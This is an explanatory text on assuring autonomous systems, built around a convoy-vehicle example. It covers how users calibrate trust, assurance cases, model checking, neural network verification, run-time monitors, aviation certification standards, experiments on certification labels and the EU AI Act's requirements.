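One signal can also reduce the effect of another without contradicting it. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Israelsen describes, a robot scouted a town for danger and advised a person whether to put on protective gear. When the robot's ability was low, explaining its advice helped build trust. When its ability was high, the explanations had no significant effect. Israelsen concludes that the robot's reliability, an implicit assurance, had overridden the explanations. Alternatively, people may already have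 trusted the reliable robot enough that explanations could not increase their trust.

The worn-looking robot from the 2019 survey, whose old tyres undermine a good planning assurance, is a harder case. The tyres are evidence about the vehicle and the assurance is about the plan, so the two don't really conflict. A supervisor could reasonably believe that the route is excellent but that the vehicle may break down before finishing it. The assurance fails if she combines the two into a general feeling that the robot is no good. Israelsen knows of no way to predict which implicit assurances will outweigh an explicit one.

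### Testing looks and displays together

As a remedy, Israelsen proposes asking users to rank a machine's features by how much each affected their trust. The supervisor would do this after working with the convoy vehicle for a while. The designer could leave the escape probability alone if it came near the top, but would know what to fix if rust came first. This is much less work than testing every feature, which Israelsen considers unrealistic.

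The weakness of this method is that people may not know what influenced them. In Salem and colleagues' experiment, nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason for obeying it, while Robinette and colleagues suspected that people followed their robot through smoke because of its authority. Authority may have mattered only in the emergency, or people may obey a machine because it seems to be in charge and then give a different reason. In the second case, a ranking would miss the cause.

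A controlled experiment avoids relying on people's explanations. The designer would test the escape probability on a clean vehicle and a rusty one, each with and without the display. The top row of this table repeats the earlier example of 100 plans, 70 good and 30 bad. A failed mission carries a penalty of 10 and a missed success a penalty of 1. The bottom row is an invented result for supervisors who are put off by the rust and ignore the display.

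| | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean vehicle | Approves 70 good and 20 bad plans (cost 200) | Approves 65 good and 7 bad plans (cost 75) |
| Rusty vehicle | Approves 49 good and 14 bad plans (cost 161) | Approves 49 good and 14 bad plans (cost 161) |

A designer who tested only the clean vehicle would conclude that the report cuts the cost by 125, when it would have no benefit on the rusty vehicles that supervisors actually use. Cohen and colleagues' experiment shows that testing signals in combination is practical, since it compared single, matching and conflicting signals on one robot. But it measured predictions and ratings rather than decisions to rely on the robot, so it is only a partial model for a convoy test.

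One way to counter a harmful cue is to add a stronger explicit signal. Kaniarasu and colleagues, whose work Israelsen reviews, gave people driving a robot an indicator that showed high, neutral or low confidence, and it reduced both overreliance and underreliance. This requires a robot that can estimate its own reliability, which most could not do in 2017, according to Israelsen. Robinette and colleagues' results suggest that a warning may also have to come during the emergency, because people disregarded what they had seen a few minutes earlier.

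Another option is to change the cue itself, as Steyvers and colleagues did with the wording of answers. Their results are the best evidence for any of these remedies, because people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only making a machine look more trustworthy doesn't have this benefit. If the designer paints over the rust, the supervisor will trust good and bad vehicles equally, and she will have lost a useful warning if the rust was a sign of poor maintenance. New tyres are a better remedy because they improve the vehicle as well as its appearance.

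## How does assuring a certifier differ from assuring a user?

A supervisor who distrusts a vehicle because its tyres are worn is judging by what she can see. A certifier, who decides whether anyone may use the vehicle, can ask for tyre inspections, test records and the source code, and take months to study them. Israelsen and Ahmed set aside this "hard" assurance in their survey. They observe that it often means little to users and that designers rarely use it to adjust a user's trust during a task.

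### Verification, validation and certification

*Verification* checks a system against its specification, and *validation* checks it against what its users need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, phrases these as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the specification requires the convoy vehicle to stop within 25 metres from 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers can verify this on a test track. But a vehicle that passes that test still fails validation if the mission roads have blind corners where it can see only 15 metres ahead.

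*Certification* is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. The authority is often a government regulator, but it can also be the buyer.

Engineers in this field also define assurance differently. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A *claim* is a true-or-false statement that some property of the system stays within certain limits. It must specify the conditions, the length of time and the amount of uncertainty, so "the vehicle is safe" is too vague to be a claim. A soothing voice that makes people trust a planner is an assurance under Israelsen and Ahmed's broad definition, but not under the standard's, because it gives no grounds for confidence.

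The standard covers confidence that the system meets its specification and that the specification meets real needs. Israelsen and Ahmed's description of hard assurance mentions only meeting the specification, so it would not cover the problem with the blind corners.

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, makes the authority part of the definition. For Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit research body, a system is *assured* when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. It is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

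1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing anything undesirable.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably use it correctly.

A system can be trustworthy without being assured, if nobody has collected the evidence that it is trustworthy. Tate compares this to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

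The condition about correct use means a certifier has to examine people as well as machines. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car can't be trustworthy even if its software works as intended. He also cites early computer aids for reading medical images such as mammograms. They helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinics they raised costs without improving detection. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. A certifier who relied on the experiments would have had accurate evidence of how the aids performed there, but not of how they would perform in clinics.

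### An assurance case for the convoy vehicle

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the developer of the convoy vehicle claims that, on daytime missions on mapped roads over the next year, the vehicle will have fewer than one collision per 1,000 hours of driving. The developer argues that collisions have three possible causes and puts an upper limit on each.

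| Cause of collision | Most per 1,000 hours | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors miss an obstacle | 0.5 | Tests on recorded drives with known obstacles | The mission roads resemble the recorded ones |
| The vehicle detects an obstacle but stops too late | 0.1 | Braking tests and a proof about the braking software | Mechanics maintain the brakes |
| The supervisor gives a wrong command | 0.3 | Simulator trials with trained supervisors | Each supervisor watches only one convoy |

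The limits add up to 0.9, which is less than one, so the claim follows if the table is right and complete. But if the table leaves out collisions in which other drivers hit the vehicle from behind, the true rate could be well above one even though every figure in the table is correct. A certifier therefore has to examine the argument as carefully as the evidence.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires the argument in an assurance case to be sound, meaning that all its premises are true and the conclusion follows from them. On a literal reading, nobody can be certain that a document is an assurance case, because a premise may later prove false. In practice, a certifier has to judge whether the premises have enough support for the risk involved.

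The developer could also support the claim by driving the vehicle for a long time. If the true rate were one collision per 1,000 hours, the chance of none in 3,000 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. So 3,000 hours without a collision would support the claim with roughly 95 per cent confidence. This is feasible for the convoy, but many developers aim for much lower failure rates. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing this with the same confidence would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars would still need 34 years, and a software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

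Developers combine tests of the product with evidence about how they built it, such as records of reviews and the supplier's history. Dstl's guide calls these product-based and process-based assurance. It also recommends trying to make the system fail, because developers who have found no evidence against their system probably haven't looked hard enough.

The same evidence won't persuade everyone. Tate points out that a manufacturer wants to know whether its liability is acceptable, a regulator whether the system complies with the law, and the public whether it will harm bystanders. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Their presence was irrelevant to regulators but might have reassured passengers.

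### Model checking

Some of the evidence in an assurance case can be mathematical. *Model checking* is an automatic method that examines every state a simplified model of a system can reach. Suppose the vehicle must never be on the bridge at the same time as the pursuer. In temporal logic, the formal language introduced earlier for controllers, this is

G ¬(vehicle on bridge ∧ pursuer on bridge)

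where G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

In the model, the vehicle can be at the start, at the approach to the bridge, on the bridge or at the north exit. It moves one place at a time and takes one step to cross the bridge. The pursuer can be on a distant road, on a side road next to the bridge or on the bridge, and at each step he can stay or move to a neighbouring place. This gives 4 × 3 = 12 states. The mission begins with the vehicle at the start and the pursuer on the distant road. The vehicle's rule is to enter the bridge if the sensors indicate that it is empty.

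1. The model checker works out which states can follow the starting one. The vehicle reaches the approach, and the pursuer is either still on the distant road or on the side road.
2. It does the same for each of the new states. If the pursuer is on the side road, the bridge is empty, so the vehicle enters. The pursuer can enter in the same step.
3. That state breaks the requirement, so the checker stops and reports the sequence of moves that led to it.

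The engineer changes the rule so that the vehicle waits unless both the bridge and the side road are empty. The checker explores the model again until it finds no new states. The system can reach nine of the 12 states, and the one with both vehicles on the bridge isn't among them. The requirement therefore holds for every sequence of moves in the model, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

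However, the model assumes that the sensors always report the pursuer's position correctly. Suppose they miss him on the side road one time in ten, and he drives from there onto the bridge half the time. Then whenever the vehicle is at the approach and he is on the side road, there is a 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, chance that they meet in the next step. The checker would find the problem immediately if the engineer added missed detections to the model, but she would have to know that the sensors could miss him. The proof also doesn't cover a pursuer who can move two places in one step, or a programming error that makes the vehicle's software differ from the model.

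A larger model can include more of these possibilities, but it quickly becomes hard to check. If the engineer adds ten sensors, each either working or broken, the 12 states become 12 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288, and every further sensor doubles that number. Engineers therefore have to simplify, and each simplification adds an assumption to the assurance case.

### Why learned components are hard to verify

Engineers usually break a broad requirement into narrow ones they can test. For example, "stop in time" might become "apply full brake pressure within 0.2 seconds". Dstl explains that this works much less well for AI-based systems, which makes the pieces of evidence harder to combine. Part of the requirement is in the training data. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers collect thousands of labelled pictures instead. If few of those pictures were taken at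 dusk, the requirement has an undocumented gap.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes the same change in aviation, where developers now infer some functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, sees a conflict with its usual methods. According to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, those methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

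The FAA also separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting during use. A system that adapts may no longer behave as it did when the certifier tested it, so assuring the user could conflict with assuring the certifier. For example, a tutoring planner that learned how best to report to each supervisor might help that supervisor judge its plans, but it would be harder to certify than one that gave everyone the same report.

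Verifying a neural network is still possible in some cases, because a network is a long series of calculations and software can sometimes prove limits on the result. Suppose a tiny network takes the vehicle's position across its lane, x, which runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It calculates the size of the steering correction in degrees, y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − 2x)
y = h₁ + h₂

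The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, but this shows only that y is at most 2. The software can find a tighter bound by considering two cases. If x is at least 0.5, then h₂ is 0, and if x is less than 0.5, then h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the requirement.

Each unit of this kind can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them could have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, so verification software has to rule out most cases without examining them. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did this for networks of 300 units from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. By the mid-2020s, the best tools could handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the language models that now plan for some robots have billions.

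The proofs for image classifiers are also narrow. They typically show that very small changes to the pixels of one picture wouldn't change the network's answer. A proof for a picture of a pedestrian at noon doesn't show that the network would recognise her at dusk. Useful requirements are easier to state when the inputs are distances and speeds, as they were for the drones.

### Run-time assurance

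If engineers can't verify a learned component, they can limit the damage it can do. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor watches a complex controller while it works and hands control to a simple, thoroughly checked one when danger is near. Suppose a neural network drives the convoy vehicle and the simple controller only brakes. The distance the vehicle needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, a is its deceleration and t is the delay before it brakes fully, including the wait until the monitor's next check. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, d is 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres. If an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the network keeps control. If the gap falls to 27 metres, the monitor applies the brakes.

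The engineers now need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the braking controller. Even if the network has learned something absurd, the vehicle will still stop for any stationary obstacle in the monitor's data. However, the monitor will also interrupt the network when it has found a safe way round the obstacle.

This method needs reliable sensors and a safe fallback action. If a learned detector misses the obstacle, the monitor uses the wrong distance. Stopping is a poor choice when a hostile pursuer is close behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, examined run-time assurance as a way to reduce risk in aircraft. It still called for new standards and certification processes for AI, and for more research on real-time monitoring.

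A takeover can also affect the supervisor's trust. If the vehicle brakes hard for no reason she can see, she may conclude that it is faulty, even though the safety mechanism worked as intended. Unless the designers add a message explaining the stop, the measure that satisfies the certifier may reduce her trust.

### Standards for learned components

Aviation authorities are still writing the rules for learned components. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, classifies AI by its relationship to its user. At Level 0, the AI processes information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, as the convoy planner does when it proposes a route for approval. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight, as the planner would if it changed the route itself while the supervisor watched. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in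 real time.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the rules cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. It plans a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released draft guidance that extends its work to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

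Engineers also need a detailed technical standard for showing that a learned component is safe. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in America, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019 and are preparing one called ED-324 or ARP6983. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027.

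In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which the organisation can issue faster than a full international standard. It builds on older standards for electronic faults (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise when nothing is broken (ISO 21448), such as when a working camera can't see through fog.

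### Soft and hard assurance compared

| | Soft assurance | Hard assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The supervisor or another user | A certifier, buyer or other authority |
| Object | The user's trust and reliance in the present situation | A claim about the system under stated conditions |
| Form | Reports, warnings, explanations and behaviour | Proofs, test results and records, linked by an argument |
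| Timing | Mostly during use | Mostly before use and after major changes |
| What failure looks like | The user relies on a bad plan or rejects a good one | The authority approves an unsafe system or keeps out a safe one |

Authorities can make the same two kinds of error as users. Dstl describes these errors as using a system too soon, while it is unsafe, and using it too late, which wastes its benefits. Topcu's *Assured Autonomy* reports on workshops whose 100-plus participants concluded that too little assurance puts the public at risk and too much may stifle innovation. But a certifier's errors have wider effects, because wrongly approving a vehicle endangers every convoy that uses it, while a supervisor who wrongly approves a plan endangers only one convoy.

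Hard assurance can succeed while soft assurance fails. The Airbus A320 that crashed while its pilots went on trusting the autopilot had been certified. Similarly, sound tests may support approving the convoy vehicle only for daytime missions on mapped roads, but a supervisor may still send it out at night because nothing on her screen warns her against it.

Soft assurance can also succeed when a machine is unsafe. Suppose the brakes fail on one steep descent in 50, the vehicle reports this accurately, and the supervisor avoids hills whenever she can. Her trust is well calibrated, but no certifier should approve the vehicle. She may decide that a mission is worth the risk, but the people who live at the bottom of the hill have no say. Even perfectly informed users can impose risks on others, which is a strong reason to have certifiers.

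Neither kind of assurance can therefore replace the other, but they can be complementary. The convoy's assurance case assumes that supervisors rarely give wrong commands, and a good report of the chance of escape can help make that true. Simulator trials that show the report's effect then provide evidence for the certifier. The designer can also use the certifier's conditions to identify what the vehicle should warn its supervisor about. Tate similarly considers explanations useful when they improve people's reliance on a system or give an authority more confidence in a claim about it.

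EASA would also make some certification decisions depend on what users do. An AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output. This is sensible if people really do the checks, but the experiments on overreliance suggest that people often accept an AI's answer when checking it takes effort. If an engineer approves every output after only a glance, the certifier has exempted a tool whose output nobody is really checking.

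### Whether designers can build trust in

Tate thinks that engineers should stop talking about "building in" trust, because trust depends on the person as well as the product. A manufacturer can make a coat durable without involving the customer, but an operator's trust changes as she gains experience, and events unrelated to the system can affect it. Tate argues that no existing design method produces appropriate trust in advance. Developers often have to work with customers and users to discover, by trial and error, how people should work with a system and what they need to know about it.

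He has a similar objection to the word "transparency", which suggests that everyone who could see into a system clearly enough would see the same truth. An explanation that helps an operator rely on a system appropriately usually differs from one that convinces a regulator. For example, the convoy supervisor might need one sentence about why the vehicle turned, while a certifier might want the error rates of every sensor that could have caused the turn.

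This counts against Israelsen and Ahmed's expectation that designers can nearly guarantee certain effects on trust by building assurances deep into an agent. The experiments on explanations also support Tate, because many sensible designs failed to improve people's decisions, and the researchers learned this only by testing the designs on users.

Tate's claim that testing isn't enough either is harder to assess, because it depends on what counts as testing. He says testing should produce evidence from human factors studies, so it already includes trials with supervisors. But trials before release can't show how a supervisor will behave after 200 uneventful missions, or after a colleague loses a convoy. Tate also accepts that designers must plan the human role early, because better training or a new display often can't fix a badly planned one. So his argument is best read as a warning that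 good design and testing are necessary for appropriate trust but don't guarantee it.

Tate is more optimistic about assurance. He wrote in 2021 that the necessary methods, tools and standards already existed, and that a lack of evidence would soon limit the use of AI more than a lack of trustworthiness. The repeated delays to ED-324 suggest that agreeing on what evidence a learned component needs has been harder than he implied.

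### Licensing machines like people

Authorities require much less evidence about the people who operate dangerous machines than about the machines themselves. A driving test, for example, covers only a tiny fraction of the situations a driver will meet. According to the University of Colorado Boulder project on assurances, authorities accept this because examining a person in every possible situation would be too expensive, and because they already have a certain level of trust in some human operators.

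*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a study of naval aviation, describes both approaches within one organisation. Engineers clear an aircraft for flight by analysing and reducing its risks. A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot mostly trusts that pilot to make good decisions when something abnormal happens. If software replaces the pilot, the engineers have to find evidence about how well it makes those decisions, which the navy previously left to the officer's judgement.

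Some researchers propose licensing machines too. The Institute for Defense Analyses' *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), which Tate co-wrote, addresses the problem that comprehensive testing is impractical or impossible when a system's behaviour can change over time. Under evidence-based licensure, an authority would allow a system to operate within limits identified by testing, while developers kept collecting evidence of its dependability. The convoy vehicle might begin with a licence for open roads in daylight and gain one for towns after 500 successful missions.

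*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. This is plausible, but an exam is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examiner who sees a learner stop for a pedestrian in a red coat can assume the learner would also stop for one in a blue coat, because she knows how people see. She can't assume this about a neural network. Public trust in a vehicle would be unwarranted if it were based on an exam that couldn't detect the vehicle's faults.

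The FAA wants developers to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as if it were human. Its malfunctions differ notably from a person's mistakes, and it can't be responsible for them, so responsibility has to remain with people such as the designer. Thousands of vehicles can also run identical copies of the same software, so a fault that an examiner misses affects the whole fleet, rather than one car as with a learner driver. However, an examiner can put software through a million simulated junctions before licensing it, which would be impossible with a person.

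The Institute for Defense Analyses also suggests that authorities might sometimes certify only particular combinations of people and systems, because they work together dependably. A supervisor who has practised extensively with the convoy planner could then be allowed to use it in towns at night, while a new colleague could use it only on open roads by day. The certifier would assess the supervisor's reliance as well as the vehicle, as Tate's condition about correct use requires. The permission would need review whenever the software changed or someone else took over.

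## Can a certificate or a proof help a user decide when to rely on a machine?

In 2017 Israelsen argued that verification, certification and explainable AI all aim to get a user to trust an agent to operate in a certain way and to treat it accordingly. If so, the proofs and test results that persuade a certifier should also help the convoy supervisor. But Israelsen found it unclear how an agent should tell its user that engineers had verified it on situations like the present one. The supervisor has to decide about one mission now, while a certificate covers a class of conditions and usually lasts for years.

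### From a class of missions to one mission

The convoy vehicle's assurance case supports a claim about a year of daytime missions on mapped roads. Suppose a certifier accepts the claim and the supervisor's screen shows a "certified" badge. The badge looks the same on every mission, so it can't help her tell a good mission from a bad one. It also concerns collisions, while she is mainly worried about the pursuer.

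To be useful during a mission, the screen would have to show whether present conditions fall inside the certified ones. On one afternoon, it might show this:

| Condition of the certificate | How to check it | This afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | Clock and light sensor | Met for the next two hours |
| Mapped roads | Compare the route with the map | Met |
| Roads like those in the test recordings | Compare camera images with the recordings | Doubtful, because of standing water |
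| Maintained brakes | Service record | Met |
| One convoy per supervisor | Log-in records | Not met, because she is watching two |

This display changes with the mission and suggests what she could do, such as handing the second convoy to a colleague. The third condition is the hardest to check because there is no clear cutoff for how closely a road must resemble the recordings.

Suppose one mission in ten falls outside the certified conditions, and the vehicle fails on 30 per cent of those missions and 2 per cent of the rest. The software flags 90 per cent of the missions outside the conditions, but wrongly flags 5 per cent of those inside. The table shows the results for 1,000 missions.

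| What the supervisor sees | Missions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within certified conditions" | 865 | 20 | 2.3% |
| "Outside certified conditions" | 135 | 28 | 21% |
| Only the badge | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The check separates fairly safe missions from much riskier ones. If it caught only half the missions outside the conditions, 3.5 per cent of the missions it passed would fail, and she would have less reason to believe its message.

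Even a perfect check gives the user only an average for the class. The reported chance of escape applies to the particular plan, but it depends on the planner's model being right. The two reports work well together because the first helps her judge whether the situation is normal for the planner and, if it is, the second tells her how good the plan is.

A proof can apply to a single case more directly. If the assumptions behind the model checker's proof about the bridge hold on this mission, the vehicle and the pursuer won't be on the bridge together. It follows that

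P(no meeting on the bridge) ≥ P(all the assumptions hold)

If the only doubt is whether the side-road sensor is working, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it is, they will avoid each other on the bridge with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The supervisor doesn't need to read the proof, but she does need to know whether the sensor is working. If it stopped working ten minutes ago, a "formally verified" badge would reassure her even though the proof no longer applies.

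Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, makes a similar point about the security of software agents. Evaluation schemes give buyers structured third-party evidence in place of an understanding no buyer could reach alone. Dykstra wants developers to state the assumptions behind such evidence and track them as the system changes. One measure he proposes is "invalidation latency". For the convoy, this could be the delay between an assumption failing and the supervisor finding out. The delay might be seconds if a sensor breaks, but a whole mission if a pursuer starts to lie in ambush.

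### Experiments on certification labels

Most research on showing certification to users has tested simple labels, like those on organic food. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. The study used an existing label for digital services, which requires an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A company that passes can use the label for three years and is audited twice during that time.

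Each person in the survey chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated both, learned about the label, and then rated both again, assuming the AI had earned it.

| Average rating out of 100 | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
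| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

No comparison group gave both ratings without seeing the label, so part of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers expected. In the interviews, several people noted that the label gave no measure of accuracy, and some thought this omission could lead to "blind trust". The label's reliability criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving right answers.

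Later experiments have had mixed results on how much labels affect trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, although trust rose among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood these least. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes a possible explanation, that labels work best on moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at either extreme.

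De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with fictional AI systems and used comparison groups. In the first, 128 people considered a program that screens job applications, and a label raised their intention to use it by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a simple label raised intention by 2.2 points, and one that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5. In the third, which recruited 846 people to represent the British population, average intention was 4.0 with the detailed label and 3.4 without it. This smaller difference is probably a better estimate of the label's effect, because the first two experiments recruited people through social media and direct messages. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were high.

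In the third experiment, people were also less willing to use an unlabelled system when they had a labelled one to compare it with (3.0 against 3.3). Their reluctance is reasonable if the unlabelled system failed an audit, but its maker may not have applied for one.

A graded label can give more information than a single badge. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. Higher grades increased people's trust in a product, their intention to use it and the price they thought it was worth. People judged unlabelled products much like those with a medium grade. A supervisor might similarly assume that an unassessed vehicle is about average.

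The wording used to describe AI can change people's general attitudes without changing their judgements about particular situations. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three scenarios. The word used did not significantly affect their judgements, but people who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought the technology would be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent.

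### Whether labels change reliance

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, measured people's actual decisions to rely on AI. Asking people whether they would use a labelled system doesn't measure whether they rely on it, and their ratings of an imaginary system can't show whether their trust was deserved. In this study, each of 330 people made 30 judgements about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each judgement, they could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants earned money for right answers.

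Some people saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a badge giving each system's accuracy on an outside test. Every system with a low score was bad, but a third of the bad systems had high scores because their weakness didn't show up in the test.

| Bad systems among the ten | Bad systems among those with a high score | Delegations to bad systems, without badges | Delegations to bad systems, with badges |
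|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 32% | 6% |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 57% | 35% |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 92% | 85% |

When three or six of the systems were bad, the badges helped people choose better systems and get about one more decision in ten right. When nine were bad, the badges had no clear benefit. A badge that is informative in one market can therefore be nearly useless in another where more bad systems pass the test.

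The badges didn't significantly change how often people delegated, and they didn't make people better at judging whether delegating would help, given their own ability. Another 30 people saw enough information to be certain which one of ten systems was good, but they delegated only 58 per cent of their decisions. This suggests that a label helps people more in choosing a system than in deciding when to rely on it. The convoy supervisor usually has only one planner, so an accuracy badge would help whoever buys the planner more than it would help her.

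OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those who believed it was certified trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After using it, their trust and vigilance depended mainly on how reliable it had been. An unreliable system fell further short of people's expectations if it had a certificate, which reduced their trust.

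The summary reports that certification improved reliance on the unreliable system, because people accepted its correct advice more often. But someone who accepted all advice would get a perfect score on this measure, which is called relative AI reliance. The finding therefore can't show that the certificate made people better at telling good advice from bad, and their lower vigilance at the start is a reason to doubt that it did.

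In each of these experiments, the label applied to the system as a whole and did not change from case to case. None of the experiments tested the kind of display the convoy supervisor needs, which would show her when conditions had moved outside the certified ones.

### Signals for the public, the commander and the operator

The Boeing 737 Max had a valid certificate when two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators cleared it to fly again after changes to the aircraft, but passengers had reason to doubt another approval. That doubt was the background to the American Airlines flight with the pilots' relatives on board, which Tate treats as an argument aimed at the psychology of public trust.

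The signal was hard to fake in one respect, because pilots who knew of a fault would hardly have invited their families. But it showed only what the pilots believed, and they relied on the same engineers and regulators as the passengers. If those experts had missed a fault, the relatives would have boarded anyway. Their presence was also weak evidence for someone deciding whether to take a different flight a month later.

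Tate draws a similar distinction between people within one organisation. He criticises a proposal that military testing should "build trust" with both the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to give it a task. The commander needs assurance that the system is fit for use, while the operator needs to rely on it appropriately, which also depends on the interface, training and experience.

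This is why the same certificate can be enough for the convoy commander but not for the supervisor. If the commander is deciding whether to use this type of vehicle for daytime missions, the certificate is directly relevant to that decision. The supervisor's decision about this afternoon's mission also depends on the standing water and the pursuer.

### Rules that require both kinds of assurance

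The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both kinds of assurance for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves most rules for road vehicles to separate laws, so a program that screens job applicants is a better example than the convoy.

Before selling such a program, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. This is hard assurance, but for hiring and most other listed uses the provider does this assessment itself. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need one under their own safety laws. The CE mark therefore often lacks the independence that Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted from a label.

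The soft assurance comes from two further duties. The provider must supply instructions for use that give the program's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. It must also design the program so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. The employer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

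These duties partly close the gap that Israelsen described, because a recruiter can compare the instructions with the case in front of her. If they warn that the program is less accurate on foreign qualifications, she can check its rating of an applicant who trained abroad. But she has to remember the warning and notice that it applies. The Act requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies, but it doesn't expressly require the program to flag each applicant who is unlike those in its tests.

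The Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products covered by certain other safety laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest.

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published in 2021 by an international engineering association, sets separate transparency levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group's scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5.

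| Level | What the user gets | In the convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works, with example situations | A manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Simulated missions |
| 3 | An explanation of what the system has just done, on request | "Why did you turn left?" |
| 4 | An answer about what it would do in a given situation | "What would you do if the pursuer blocked the bridge?" |
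| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | A running commentary that gives more detail when the route changes |

Separate scales show that serving one audience doesn't necessarily serve another. For example, a planner could give certifiers all the evidence they need while its supervisor has only a manual. However, the levels measure what information is available, and the experiments on explanations show that more information doesn't always improve decisions. A planner at level 3 could explain every turn without reporting that it was on a kind of road where nobody had tested it.

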